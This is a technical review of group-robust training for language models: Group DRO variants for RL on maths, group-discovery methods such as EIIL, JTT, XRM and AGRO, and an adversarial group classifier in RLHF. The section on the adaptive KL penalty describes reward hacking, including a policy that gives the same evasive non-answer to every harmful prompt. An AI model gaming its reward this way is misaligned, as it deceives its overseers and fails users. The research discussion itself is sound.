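One more response to a prompt reduces its term by about $v_b/n_b^2$. An allocation is optimal when that saving is the same in every bin, since otherwise it would pay to move a response from one bin to another. With the average fixed at $\bar n$, this gives

$$n_b=\bar n\,\frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j q_j\sqrt{v_j}}$$

For example, suppose 80% of the prompts are in a quiet bin with $v=1$ and 20% are in a noisy bin with $v=16$. The denominator is $0.8\times1+0.2\times4=1.6$, so with an average of 4 responses per prompt, the quiet bin gets 2.5 per prompt and the noisy bin gets 10. The noise falls from 1.0 under a uniform allocation to 0.64. Allocating in proportion to $v$ would give 1 and 16 responses per prompt, and the noise would be 1.0, the same as under a uniform allocation.

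The controller tries different whole numbers of responses for each bin and learns from the results, rather than calculating this formula. It applies a penalty per response, which rises when a batch exceeds the budget, and selects a combination that meets the required average. The accompanying proof assumes a fixed policy and fixed bin shares, but both change during training. Using a noise measure estimated from the training logs, Panaganti and colleagues calculate reductions of 37.1%, 22.6% and 33.4% for their three models, compared with giving every prompt four responses.

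Some of the reported reallocation is too large to be possible. At step 300, over 80% of the 4B model's budget reportedly went to bins containing less than 20% of the prompts. But with at most 12 responses per prompt and an average of 4, a fifth of the prompts can receive no more than $0.2\times12/4=60\%$ of the budget. Similarly, no prompt can get 10 times as many responses as under the uniform baseline, because the maximum of 12 is only three times the baseline's 4. The 80% figure may come from adding up each bin's responses per prompt without weighting by the number of prompts in the bin.

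Using the same responses for the classifier and for training creates a further complication. A prompt with a 10% success rate has a 19% chance of at least one correct answer in two attempts, and a 72% chance in twelve. Extra responses would therefore move it into an easier-looking bin even if the policy had learned nothing. Drawing a separate eight responses for the classifier avoids this, but uses compute that the budget of four doesn't include.

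### Results on mathematics problems

Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3-Base language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO 14.1k, a set of English-language mathematics problems. None of the models had supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Each algorithm ran separately. The table gives pass@8 as a percentage.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
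| Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

The gains are 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points, or 9% to 13% relative to GRPO. The team also measured average accuracy over eight responses on five mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA, a set of science questions. Both algorithms beat the baseline on all six benchmarks at all three model sizes, though sometimes only slightly. On the 1.7B model, Prompt-GDRO raised accuracy from 50.62% to 63.20% on MATH 500 but only from 14.56% to 14.61% on Minerva.

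That consistency makes it unlikely that the improvement is an accident of one benchmark, but it is harder to tell how much of it comes from the bins. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which favours runs that fluctuate more, and the team reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. There was also no control with random bins, and some of the gain might remain with random bins, as it did for EQPO. The baseline was plain GRPO, which does not filter out prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, so even a crude method that avoided those prompts might have beaten it.

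The bins changed a lot as the models learned. For the 1.7B model, about 45% of prompts were still in the lowest bin at step 605. For the 8B model, the lowest bin was nearly empty by step 430, and most prompts were in the top two.

None of these scores measures worst-group performance, which Group DRO is meant to improve. The only direct evidence of that improvement comes from a smaller, self-described toy study of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH dataset. Worst-group pass@1 (accuracy with a single response) was 33.92% with GRPO, 37.7% with a "class-based" version of Group DRO and 39.6% with the scoring rule in Prompt-GDRO.

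Panaganti and colleagues don't define the groups in that study. They can't be the ten difficulty bins, because the class-based version spread its weight over about 12 groups and Prompt-GDRO over about 24. They may be the 35 combinations of MATH's seven subject labels and five difficulty levels, but that is a guess. If so, the result is for labelled groups and is little evidence about groups found without labels. The study also didn't repeat its runs with different seeds, and the 1.9-point difference between the two versions of Group DRO is small. In a group of 150 test problems, with one response to each, an accuracy near 38% would have a standard error of about 4 points.

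No independent replication of either algorithm seems to have appeared by October 2026. The abstract the ICLR conference lists for *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven RL for LLM Reasoning* gives the same 9–13% gains on the same data and models.

### Which prompts deserve the effort

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses the current success rate to filter prompts. It measures each prompt's success rate from its current rollouts, drops prompts outside preset limits, and keeps sampling others until the batch is full. It prefers prompts with middling success rates because a lower bound on the policy's expected improvement grows with the variance of success. For a reward of 0 or 1, this variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%. The version published at a 2026 conference reports gains of up to 12% in less than half the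 training steps of standard GRPO. These results can't be compared directly with those of Prompt-GDRO because the experimental conditions differ, but a simple filter may well provide much of the same benefit.

*DRIFT* (2026) arrives at a similar range by asking how often a rollout group will contain both right and wrong responses. With eight responses, the probability is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

which is at least 83.2% for any success rate between 20% and 80%. At a success rate of 5%, it's only 34%. Most of that 20–80% range falls within the top bin of the online difficulty classifier, so the classifier can't separate the prompts that *DRIFT* treats as most reliable from the ones the policy has already solved.

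The prompts most likely to give a usable signal aren't necessarily the ones that teach the policy most. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tested this with three random seeds. Moving from medium to moderately harder prompts during training gave better final performance than staying with medium ones, but moving on to still harder prompts consistently reduced it. This result is stronger evidence than a single run, and it counts against always training on the prompts with the lowest success rate. It also fits the results of Prompt-GDRO, where the weights concentrated on prompts that were hard for the policy but not hopeless.

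Disagreement is sharper about how many responses to generate for each question. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) argues that very easy and very hard questions may need more responses, while moderately difficult ones may need fewer. One of its examples replaces eight responses to each of two questions with four to the easier and twelve to the harder. The square-root rule would often give the harder question fewer responses than the easier one, because nearly all responses to a very hard question are wrong, so their correctness varies little.

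Rollout-GDRO's recommendation is meant to make an existing training signal less noisy, while the one in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs* is meant to obtain a signal where there might be none. For a question with a 5% success rate, going from eight to twelve responses raises the chance of at least one correct response from 34% to 46%. Whether that increase justifies generating four more responses depends on how much the policy learns from a rare success, which neither calculation measures.

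Extra responses can also lower a policy's pass@256, its chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports nine GRPO runs, one for each combination of easy, medium or hard training data and 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. More responses slightly raised average accuracy at every difficulty, but they lowered pass@256 at some difficulties and raised it at others. A policy can evidently become more consistent on problems it already solves while losing its occasional successes on others. Panaganti's team measured only pass@8, so its results don't show whether either algorithm causes such losses.

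### What the bins leave out

Panaganti and colleagues' grouping method needs no topic or user labels. They call it "data-agnostic" and suggest that it would work for mathematics, code or creative writing, but the classifier needs a way to decide that a response is correct, which creative writing lacks. One could instead set a threshold on a reward model's score, but the reward model's mistakes would then affect the bins. The method also requires using each prompt several times. The experiments trained only on mathematics with checkable answers.

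The current success rate is a good enough guide for allocating training effort, and mistakes do fairly little harm. A prompt placed in the wrong bin by chance gets the wrong weight or number of responses for a few visits, but later records can correct the error. Tests on fresh rollouts would show how often prompts are misplaced.

This isn't enough to support a claim of robustness across domains, partly because the bins are defined by the outcome that training is supposed to improve. Prompts in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2 have an estimated pass@8 of about 0.15 at both the beginning and end of training, because prompts leave the bin as the policy improves on them. The accuracy of the worst bin therefore can't show much progress until the bin is empty, and a shrinking bin doesn't show which kinds of prompt have left.

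Suppose a low-success bin contains 100 algebra problems and 100 geometry problems. During training, 80 of the algebra problems move up and 30 more geometry problems drop in. The bin shrinks from 200 prompts to 150, which looks like progress, but the number of geometry problems in it rises from 100 to 130. Detecting this requires a subject label, or at least a grouping that doesn't change with the success rate. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate their algorithms under distribution shift, and that the learned weighting might overfit to peculiarities of one dataset.

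The classifier also doesn't use the text of a prompt. It can't place a new prompt in a bin until the policy has tried to answer it, and two prompts with nearly identical wording can end up in different bins. Someone would have to read the hard prompts to find out what they have in common.

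## Training a classifier to make the gap between groups as large as possible

Success-rate bins don't account for the content of prompts, and clusters based on content may have little relation to where the policy fails. A third option is to train a gap-maximising classifier, which assigns examples to groups so that the main model's performance differs between them as much as possible. The main model then trains on those groups and, ideally, stops relying on whatever caused the gap. The method was first used with image and text classifiers, where researchers could compare the discovered groups with known ones, and Zheng and colleagues later brought it to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

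### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

Invariant learning is a family of methods that look for features with the same meaning in every group. In Waterbirds, the bird's own shape indicates its type on any background, whereas water in the background indicates a waterbird only in some groups of pictures. If $\Phi(x)$ stands for the features that a model extracts from example $x$, and $y$ for the label, the condition is

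$$\mathbb E[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,e_1]=\mathbb E[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,e_2]$$

for every feature value $h$ and every pair of groups $e_1$ and $e_2$. Such methods need groups to begin with. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turned the condition round to get them. Their method, EIIL, first searches for the two groups that violate the condition most, then trains a new model on those groups.

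The search starts from a reference model, usually an ordinary classifier trained on all the data. (It has nothing to do with the reference model in a KL penalty.) EIIL freezes this classifier and gives each training example a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to group $e$. The probabilities start at random, and the algorithm adjusts them in small steps to increase

$$\sum_{e\in\{1,2\}}\left\|\nabla_w\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\right\|_{w=1}$$

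Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\Phi(x_i)$ is the classifier's output, and $w$ multiplies that output. The gradient is zero when making the classifier slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss on the group.

Suppose the reference classifier looks only at the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the pictures of each kind of bird, and that it is always 95% confident. The gradient is −0.147 on a matching picture, where it should have been more confident, and 2.80 on a mismatched one, where it should have been much less confident. These cancel over the whole dataset, because $0.95\times0.147$ and $0.05\times2.80$ are both 0.14, and they roughly cancel within each half of a random split. The penalty is largest when one group contains all the mismatched pictures and the other all the matching ones.

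In the second stage, EIIL samples a group for each example from the first stage's final probabilities. It then trains a new classifier from scratch, either by minimising the penalty that the first stage maximised or by using Group DRO. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the groups and updating the classifier, but found no benefit.

### Which split violates the condition most

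Creager and colleagues consider a simple case in which the label $y$ and a spurious feature $z$ each take two values and the reference model uses only $z$. They prove that splitting the examples into those with $y=z$ and those with $y\neq z$ violates the condition as much as possible.

Among the pictures with water behind the bird, all those in the first group show waterbirds, and none in the second do. The reference model extracts the same feature from all these pictures, but their average label is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, the largest possible difference. For pictures with land behind the bird, the averages are reversed. A classifier that uses only the bird can satisfy the condition on these groups, so the second stage strongly encourages the classifier to discard the background.

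Putting all waterbirds in one group and all landbirds in the other also reaches the maximum, because the average labels for each background are again 1 and 0. But this split gives the second stage no information about backgrounds. The gradient penalty avoids it in the example above because matching and mismatched pictures cancel within each type of bird.

For large datasets, Creager and colleagues used a shortcut that lacks this protection. It sorts examples into bins by the reference model's confidence and splits each bin by label. Either half of a bin can go to either group, so the final groups may separate right from wrong predictions or just separate the labels. The team reports that the shortcut separated right from wrong predictions on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments marked as toxic or not. But Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, examined the experimental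 details and concluded that EIIL had used the labels as groups.

### A reference model that fails in the right way

On Waterbirds, EIIL with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while Group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. Average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. EIIL put most of the pictures with mismatched backgrounds in the same group.

The search worked better on Waterbirds when the reference model hadn't finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect that a network learns easy features such as background colour early, and EIIL needs the reference model to rely on those features. A fully trained network may have memorised the exceptions, so it makes few mistakes for EIIL to use.

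They tested this dependence on images of handwritten digits in which colour was correlated with the label during training, but the correlation was reversed at test time. They gave 25% of the images the wrong label, so that colour predicted the training label better than shape did. A classifier trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored 13.8% on the test. EIIL scored 68.4%, close to the 75% that a perfect classifier could reach with these labels. Invariant learning with the dataset's own groups scored 65.5%, but its difference from EIIL is probably just variation between runs.

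The team then reduced the share of wrong labels. When it fell below about 10%, shape became a better predictor than colour, ordinary training learned shape, and EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when its reference model was hand-coded to look only at colour. EIIL can therefore make things worse when the reference model is already good, and someone without group labels may not know whether the model is good.

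### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) forms groups without a search. The method trains an ordinary classifier for a limited time and puts the training examples that the classifier gets wrong into an error set. It then trains a second classifier from scratch on data in which each example from the error set appears several times.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO with the true groups. The 86.7% is higher than EIIL's 78.7%, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the worst-group accuracy of the two teams' ordinary classifiers differed by 12 points. Across four image and text datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO with the true groups.

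The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. Based on the rates that Liu and colleagues report, about half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. They suggest that the classifier got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind were rare in the training data. Removing these pictures lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so an error set can improve training without isolating one spurious feature.

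In another test, the team replaced each picture in the error set with a random one from the same true group. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, at 86%. The mix of birds and backgrounds apparently mattered more than the individual pictures, which is good evidence that the method wasn't just picking out odd photographs. Repeating the test requires knowing each picture's true group, though.

Keeping the error set fixed also seems to matter. Updating it every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when updating it every 50. CVaR DRO, a related method that always trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss, reached 75.9%. The share of waterbirds on land in that fraction swung between 1% and 10% during training. In reinforcement learning, a fixed set goes out of date as the policy improves, but updating it too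 often could bring back this instability.

### The labels needed for tuning

Just Train Twice trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used some to choose its settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, lower than their ordinary classifier's. A labelled validation set of 119 pictures gave 86.9%, but one half that size gave 76.0%. Labelling 119 pictures takes little work compared with labelling the training data, but someone must already suspect that backgrounds are the problem.

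In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) argue that needing group labels to choose a method's settings defeats the purpose of discovering groups. They report that earlier discovery methods reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the first classifier was stopped at exactly the right time, but 68% otherwise. Their method, XRM, trains two networks on different random halves of the data. When one network is confidently wrong about an example it hasn't trained on, its prediction may replace the example's label, which makes both networks rely more on the spurious feature. After training, the examples that either network gets wrong form one group and the rest form the other. XRM uses the number of replaced labels to choose its settings, so it needs no group labels.

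With Group DRO, XRM's groups gave 88.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.5% for human labels. Averaged over seven datasets, XRM's groups gave 78.1% and human labels 70.1%, but the whole advantage came from one dataset of coloured digits. On the other six, XRM came close to human labels without using any group labels, averaging 79.5% against 80.1%. Pezeshki and colleagues also mention work on label noise that treats confident mistakes on held-out examples as a sign of a wrong label. XRM uses the same signal to find minority groups, so when some labels are wrong, it could group mislabelled examples with minority examples.

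### AGRO

EIIL gives each training example its own probability, so it can't assign a group to a new example. AGRO, the method of Paranjape and colleagues, instead trains a small network, the grouper, which takes a description of an example and returns a probability for each of several groups. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \max_g\ \frac{\sum_i P_\phi(g\mid f_i)\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i P_\phi(g\mid f_i)}$$

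where $f_i$ describes example $i$, $\phi$ contains the grouper's parameters, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the classifier's loss on the example. The fraction is the mean loss of group $g$. The grouper tries to make the highest group loss as high as possible, while the classifier tries to lower it.

The description $f_i$ contains the example's true label, its features from a general pretrained network and from a classifier trained on the task, and the classifier's predicted probability for each label. These probabilities come from classifiers that were not trained on the example, because a large network often makes no mistakes on its training data.

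AGRO's objective sets the grouper against the classifier, but the experiments used only one round. The team trained a weak classifier for three epochs, then the grouper, and then the final classifier on the groups. More rounds took a lot of compute without improving results, and switching between the two models after every batch lowered worst-group accuracy. As tested, AGRO is therefore closer to EIIL's two stages than its objective suggests.

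A randomly initialised grouper put every example in the same group. A likely reason is that the published pseudocode adds up a group's losses without dividing by the group's size, so adding examples to a group can raise its total. To avoid ending up with a single group, Paranjape and colleagues first trained the grouper to reproduce clusters from DOMINO, an earlier method that clusters examples by their features, labels and predictions.

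The table gives accuracy in percent on one known difficult group per dataset. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the difficult group is contradictions that contain a negation. In CivilComments, the group is toxic comments that mention Black people.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Just Train Twice | EIIL | AGRO | Group DRO, true groups |
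|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 75.8 | 54.3 | 71.9 | 76.1 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| Waterbirds | 90.2 | 96.2 | 83.5 | 78.8 | 96.2 | 97.7 |
| CelebA | 39.6 | 57.7 | 75.8 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 86.8 |
| CivilComments | 58.3 | 52.8 | 40.7 | 88.7 | 72.0 | 71.7 |

Paranjape and colleagues report that AGRO performed 8% better on average than earlier discovery methods on known worst groups. AGRO averages 79.9% in this table, compared with 74.8% for EIIL, the next best. It was the only discovery method to beat ordinary training on all four datasets, but MultiNLI was the only dataset where it beat every other discovery method.

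The comparison also puts the older methods at a disadvantage. The team chose their models without group labels, although Just Train Twice depends on them, and EIIL used the class labels as groups on every dataset here except Waterbirds. When the team allowed selection by a known worst group on Waterbirds, EIIL scored 97.0% and AGRO 96.2%. According to an appendix, the team also tuned one of AGRO's settings on known worst-group accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with calling the method completely unsupervised.

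There is better evidence that the adversarial step itself helped. On MultiNLI, training directly on the DOMINO clusters gave 76.8% on the difficult group, and adding the adversarial step raised this to 79.2%. On Waterbirds, adding the step raised the score from 77.4% to 94.7%.

### What people saw in AGRO's groups

The team also tested whether people could recognise what the examples in each of AGRO's groups had in common. It took the five groups with the highest error rates from each of three datasets: MultiNLI, CelebA and a set of film reviews. Each annotator saw a few examples from a group, then chose which of two further examples belonged to it. They were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

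The test had only 15 groups. Three people judged each one, and they mostly agreed, so the 45 answers carry less information than 45 independent ones would. With 15 independent answers, the standard error around 50% would be about 13 percentage points. The annotators also saw the model's predictions. If a group consisted mainly of sentence pairs that the model had labeled "neutral", an annotator could pick the right example by matching that word without noticing anything about the sentences.

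Some of the groups look coherent. In one MultiNLI group, the second sentence contained words such as "all" or "only" and the model predicted "neutral". In another, the two sentences contained antonyms and the model predicted "contradiction". Annotators made small edits that they thought would change the prediction, and the edits within a group often followed a pattern. The team did not check the predictions while the annotators worked, so the edits show what people believed the model relied on.

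For this study, Paranjape and colleagues had AGRO form many groups of fewer than 100 examples each, whereas training used at most 24 groups. The study therefore gives little information about the larger groups that improved accuracy. Very small groups also contained errors in the data. When AGRO formed 500 groups on CelebA, one contained pictures of a red-haired celebrity whom the dataset labelled as blond. The model correctly predicted "not blond", but the wrong label made its error rate on that group look high.

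### What happens with returns

In reinforcement learning, a gap-maximising classifier would use each response's return, which is its total reward. Suppose the classifier can put any response in either of two groups and is trained only to maximise the difference between the groups' mean returns.

Fix the sizes first, with $k$ of the $n$ responses in the low group. If the low group contains a response with return $a$ and the high group contains one with a smaller return $b$, swap them. The low group's mean falls by $(a-b)/k$ and the high group's mean rises by $(a-b)/(n-k)$, so the gap grows by

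$$(a-b)\left(\frac1k+\frac1{n-k}\right)$$

which is always positive. Repeat this until no such pair is left. Every return in the low group is then at most as large as every return in the high group. The best split is therefore a threshold on return, whatever the responses contain.

To choose the size as well, the classifier only has to compare thresholds. For the six returns 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, the results are:

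| Returns in the low group | Low mean | High mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The classifier puts the response with zero reward in a group by itself. That response may come from a difficult domain, or the reward model may have misjudged it, but the gap is the same size either way. Chance alone can also produce a large gap. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the best split separates successes from failures, with a gap of 1, even if every prompt has the same underlying success rate.

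Just Train Twice also uses a threshold. With two classes, a wrong prediction gives the true label a probability below 50%, so the error set contains the examples with a loss above $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The method worked on Waterbirds because the first classifier's losses were related to backgrounds and to the rarity of waterbirds. A policy's low returns may not have a common cause like this.

### Limits on the classifier

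If a classifier is trained only to widen the gap between groups, its objective doesn't favor grouping examples by content. Any connection between its groups and a topic or kind of user must therefore come from limits on how small a group can be, how flexible the classifier is, and which inputs it receives.

A minimum group size prevents the classifier from isolating one response. If each group must contain at least three of the six, the largest possible gap is 0.33. The split is still a threshold, so the minimum protects against single outliers but doesn't make the groups meaningful. EIIL has a mild version of this limit built in, because its penalty divides by the size of the whole dataset rather than the group, so one example alone adds little. For AGRO, Paranjape and colleagues considered only numbers of groups for which the average group held more than 5% of the examples, though individual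 groups could be smaller.

Limiting capacity means using a classifier too simple to memorise individual examples. EIIL has no such limit. It gives every example its own adjustable probability, so two identical pictures could go to different groups. The reference model determines what its groups contain. A large language model that reads the prompts would have almost as much freedom, because it could learn a separate answer for each prompt in a small training set. AGRO's grouper is much more restricted, with one hidden layer of 64 or 128 units.

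Even a small classifier can reproduce a performance threshold if its inputs reveal performance. AGRO's inputs include both the true label and the predicted probability of that label, and the held-out loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The grouper can therefore sort examples by difficulty while almost ignoring their content. Leaving out predictions, labels and rewards would force the grouper to use content, but would also make some error patterns harder to find.

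Suppose the classifier for the six returns takes only the subject of each prompt as input. Three prompts are about geometry, with returns of 0, 0.7 and 0.8, and three are about algebra, with returns of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The means are 0.5 and 0.7, so the gap is only 0.2. Geometry looks harder only because of the zero, since the other two geometry prompts average 0.75. Restricting the inputs ensures that the groups can be described, here by subject, but more data is needed to tell whether that description is related to the low returns.

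Of these limits, the choice of inputs does the most to tie groups to content, provided the classifier is too simple to memorise each prompt. A minimum group size also helps by reducing the influence of individual outliers. However, tightening any of these limits may make the classifier miss a real weakness that affects few prompts or depends on something its inputs leave out.

A second dataset can add another restriction. Han and Zou's *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* compares the training data with data that contains a different mix of groups, such as a validation set. The method looks for a feature that predicts the label well in training but has a different relationship with it in the comparison data. In Waterbirds, this would be the background rather than the bird's shape. The method needs comparison data in which the correlation changes.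 Some outside information of this kind may be necessary, because *ZIN* (2022) gives an example in which two processes produce the same pooled data but have different spurious features.

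## Training the group classifier and the policy against each other

Creager et al. and Paranjape et al. tried alternating between grouping examples and training the main model, but neither team found that it helped. Both teams worked with fixed examples, whereas a policy's responses change as it trains, so Zheng et al. alternate throughout training. Each update to their classifier widens the reward gap between groups, and each update to the policy narrows the gap and raises the average reward.

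### One iteration

Each iteration starts like ordinary PPO. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the critic predicts the returns. The team adds a small classifier to the critic's last layer. For each trajectory $\tau$ (a prompt with its response), the classifier outputs the probability $p_\phi(g\mid\tau)$ that the trajectory belongs to group $g$. The main experiments use two groups, as in EIIL.

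The critic is a natural place for the classifier because it already learns to tell high-return trajectories from low-return ones. The critic also starts as a copy of the reward model, so the classifier inherits the reward model's features, including any that reflect mistakes. The classifier's input includes the response, so it can put two answers to the same question in different groups, and the groups need not be kinds of prompt.

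The next step is to compute each group's mean return, counting every trajectory in proportion to its probability of membership:

$$R_g=\frac{\sum_i p_\phi(g\mid\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)}{\sum_i p_\phi(g\mid\tau_i)}$$

The critic then trains on its usual task of predicting returns plus a second one, which is to make the variance of the group returns as large as possible. Finally the policy, with parameters $\theta$, takes a step to increase

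$$J(\theta)-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_M)$$

where $J$ is the ordinary expected return, $M$ is the number of groups and $\beta=0.01$. The next iteration repeats all this with fresh responses.

### A step with invented numbers

Suppose the policy has written four responses. The table shows each response's return and the probability that it belongs to group 1, before and after the classifier trains. A single real update would change the probabilities much less.

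| Response | Return | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Before training, group 1 has a mean return of 0.875 and group 2 has 0.625. Afterwards the means are 1.3 and 0.2, so the gap has grown from 0.25 to 1.1. With two groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap, or about 0.30 after training.

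The policy's objective is now $0.75-0.01\times0.30=0.747$. To see what the penalty does to training, consider how much a small improvement in each group would add to that objective. Without the penalty, two groups of equal size each have a weight of 0.5. With it, the weights are

$$\frac12-\frac{\beta}{2}(R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}})\quad\text{and}\quad\frac12+\frac{\beta}{2}(R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}})$$

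for the better and the weaker group. Here that gives 0.4945 and 0.5055, so progress on the weaker group counts about 2% more than progress on the better one.

This changes the weights very little. The team normalised the reward scores and clipped them at 5. If that means a range from −5 to 5, the widest possible gap in reward is 10, ignoring the KL penalty, and it would move the weights only to 0.45 and 0.55. Group DRO would put nearly all the weight on the weaker group. It's surprising that so small a change would produce the improvements the paper reports.

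The printed definition of return may explain this. It multiplies the return from each token onwards by the policy's probability for that token, then adds up the results over the response. Suppose two responses both score 1 and have an average token probability of 0.5, but one is 40 tokens long and the other is 200. Their returns would be about 20 and 100, and that gap of 80 would shift the weights to 0.1 and 0.9. Under this definition, the classifier could also widen the gap simply by separating long responses from short ones.

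The formula may be loose notation for the expected return, and one result suggests this. When the team set $\beta$ to 1, the method won 27.4% of comparisons and lost 36.9%. With ordinary returns and the gap of 1.1 above, the weights would be −0.05 and 1.05, so training would slightly reward the policy for doing worse on its better group, which fits a moderate loss. With a gap of 80, the better group's weight would be about −40, and the policy would probably perform far worse than it did.

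The choice of $\beta$ evidently matters, but two versions of the paper's training details give different values for it. One gives 0.01 for the policy and 1 for the critic, and the critic's value matches the main text. The other gives 0.1 for both. The batch size is also 64 in one version and 128 in the other, so anyone reproducing the work would have to try both versions.

### The adaptive KL penalty

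The team also uses the groups to decide how far the policy may move from its starting point. Ordinary PPO charges every response at the same rate. Here the rate depends on the probability that the response belongs to the better group:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\eta\,p_\phi(g_{\text{high}}\mid x,y)\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The reference model is the fine-tuned model, and the training details give a coefficient $\eta$ of 0.05. If the KL term is 10 for both A and D in the example, a fixed penalty would be 0.5 for each, while the adaptive penalty is 0.45 for A and 0.05 for D.

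The heavier penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. In a conference talk, Zheng and colleagues showed a policy that had come to give the same reply to every harmful prompt. When asked whether it was all right to eat a peanut butter sandwich near a colleague with an allergy, it answered, "I'm sorry, I don't understand your question. Could you please rephrase it?" Such a reply earns its reward easily, so the classifier should put it in the better group, where the heavier penalty discourages the policy from moving further towards it. The lighter penalty on the other group gives the policy more freedom to search for better answers to prompts it handles badly.

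The adaptive penalty is also weaker overall. The probabilities for the two groups add up to one, so if the groups are about the same size, the average rate is half of $\eta$. A fair comparison would therefore include a fixed penalty of about 0.025, in case PPO does better with a weaker one. The paper's training curves partly address this by showing that the adaptive version reaches a higher reward for the same KL divergence. But that reward comes from the reward model, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model could show the same improvement.

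The gap between groups may also shrink without any change in the responses, because PPO normally includes the KL penalty in the return. Reducing response D's penalty from 0.5 to 0.05 raises its return by 0.45, while a smaller reduction in response A's penalty raises its return by only 0.05.

### Results against PPO and DPO

All the experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, so the results come from an early period of this kind of training. For dialogue, the team first fine-tuned the model on 52,000 conversations that users had shared, then used about 161,000 human comparisons from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness by the AI company Anthropic. For summaries, the team fine-tuned the model on 123,169 Reddit posts with summaries written by people, then used comparisons between pairs of generated summaries.

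Human judges and GPT-4 each compared the new method's answers with those of the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning, PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with a fixed KL penalty, and DPO. They were not told which method had produced each answer, and they could declare a tie. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the new method won and lost.

| Opponent | Judge | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
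|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | GPT-4 | 58.9 / 19.8 | 39.6 / 7.7 | 77.8 / 9.8 |
| | Human | 57.4 / 17.3 | 38.5 / 12.1 | 74.3 / 14.3 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | GPT-4 | 58.2 / 16.5 | 40.1 / 4.8 | 46.3 / 32.2 |
| | Human | 65.8 / 8.4 | 38.0 / 9.5 | 44.2 / 30.8 |
| PPO, fixed KL penalty | GPT-4 | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| | Human | 38.7 / 25.8 | 28.5 / 10.8 | 37.1 / 20.2 |
| DPO | GPT-4 | 29.6 / 29.5 | 33.2 / 13.9 | 30.4 / 21.5 |
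| | Human | 30.5 / 26.5 | 30.3 / 13.2 | 32.1 / 22.3 |

PPO with a fixed penalty is the most informative baseline because the new method modifies it. PPO without the penalty is a weak baseline on the dialogue data, where the team says its training became unstable and tended to produce meaningless text. The new method won more often than it lost against PPO with the fixed penalty on all three tasks, though nearly two thirds of GPT-4's verdicts on helpful prompts were ties. On harmful prompts, it performed as well as DPO, which needs no groups, critic or separate reward model, so the extra components are hard to justify if harmful prompts are the main concern.

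The agreement between the human judges and GPT-4 is reassuring, especially given GPT-4's instructions. The team asked GPT-4 "to assess the potential harm" in the two responses and to consider their effects on the user and society. They used almost the same words for summaries, where most readers would care more about accuracy and coverage. The human judges considered usefulness and quality as well as harm, so their column is the better guide for the helpful prompts and the summaries.

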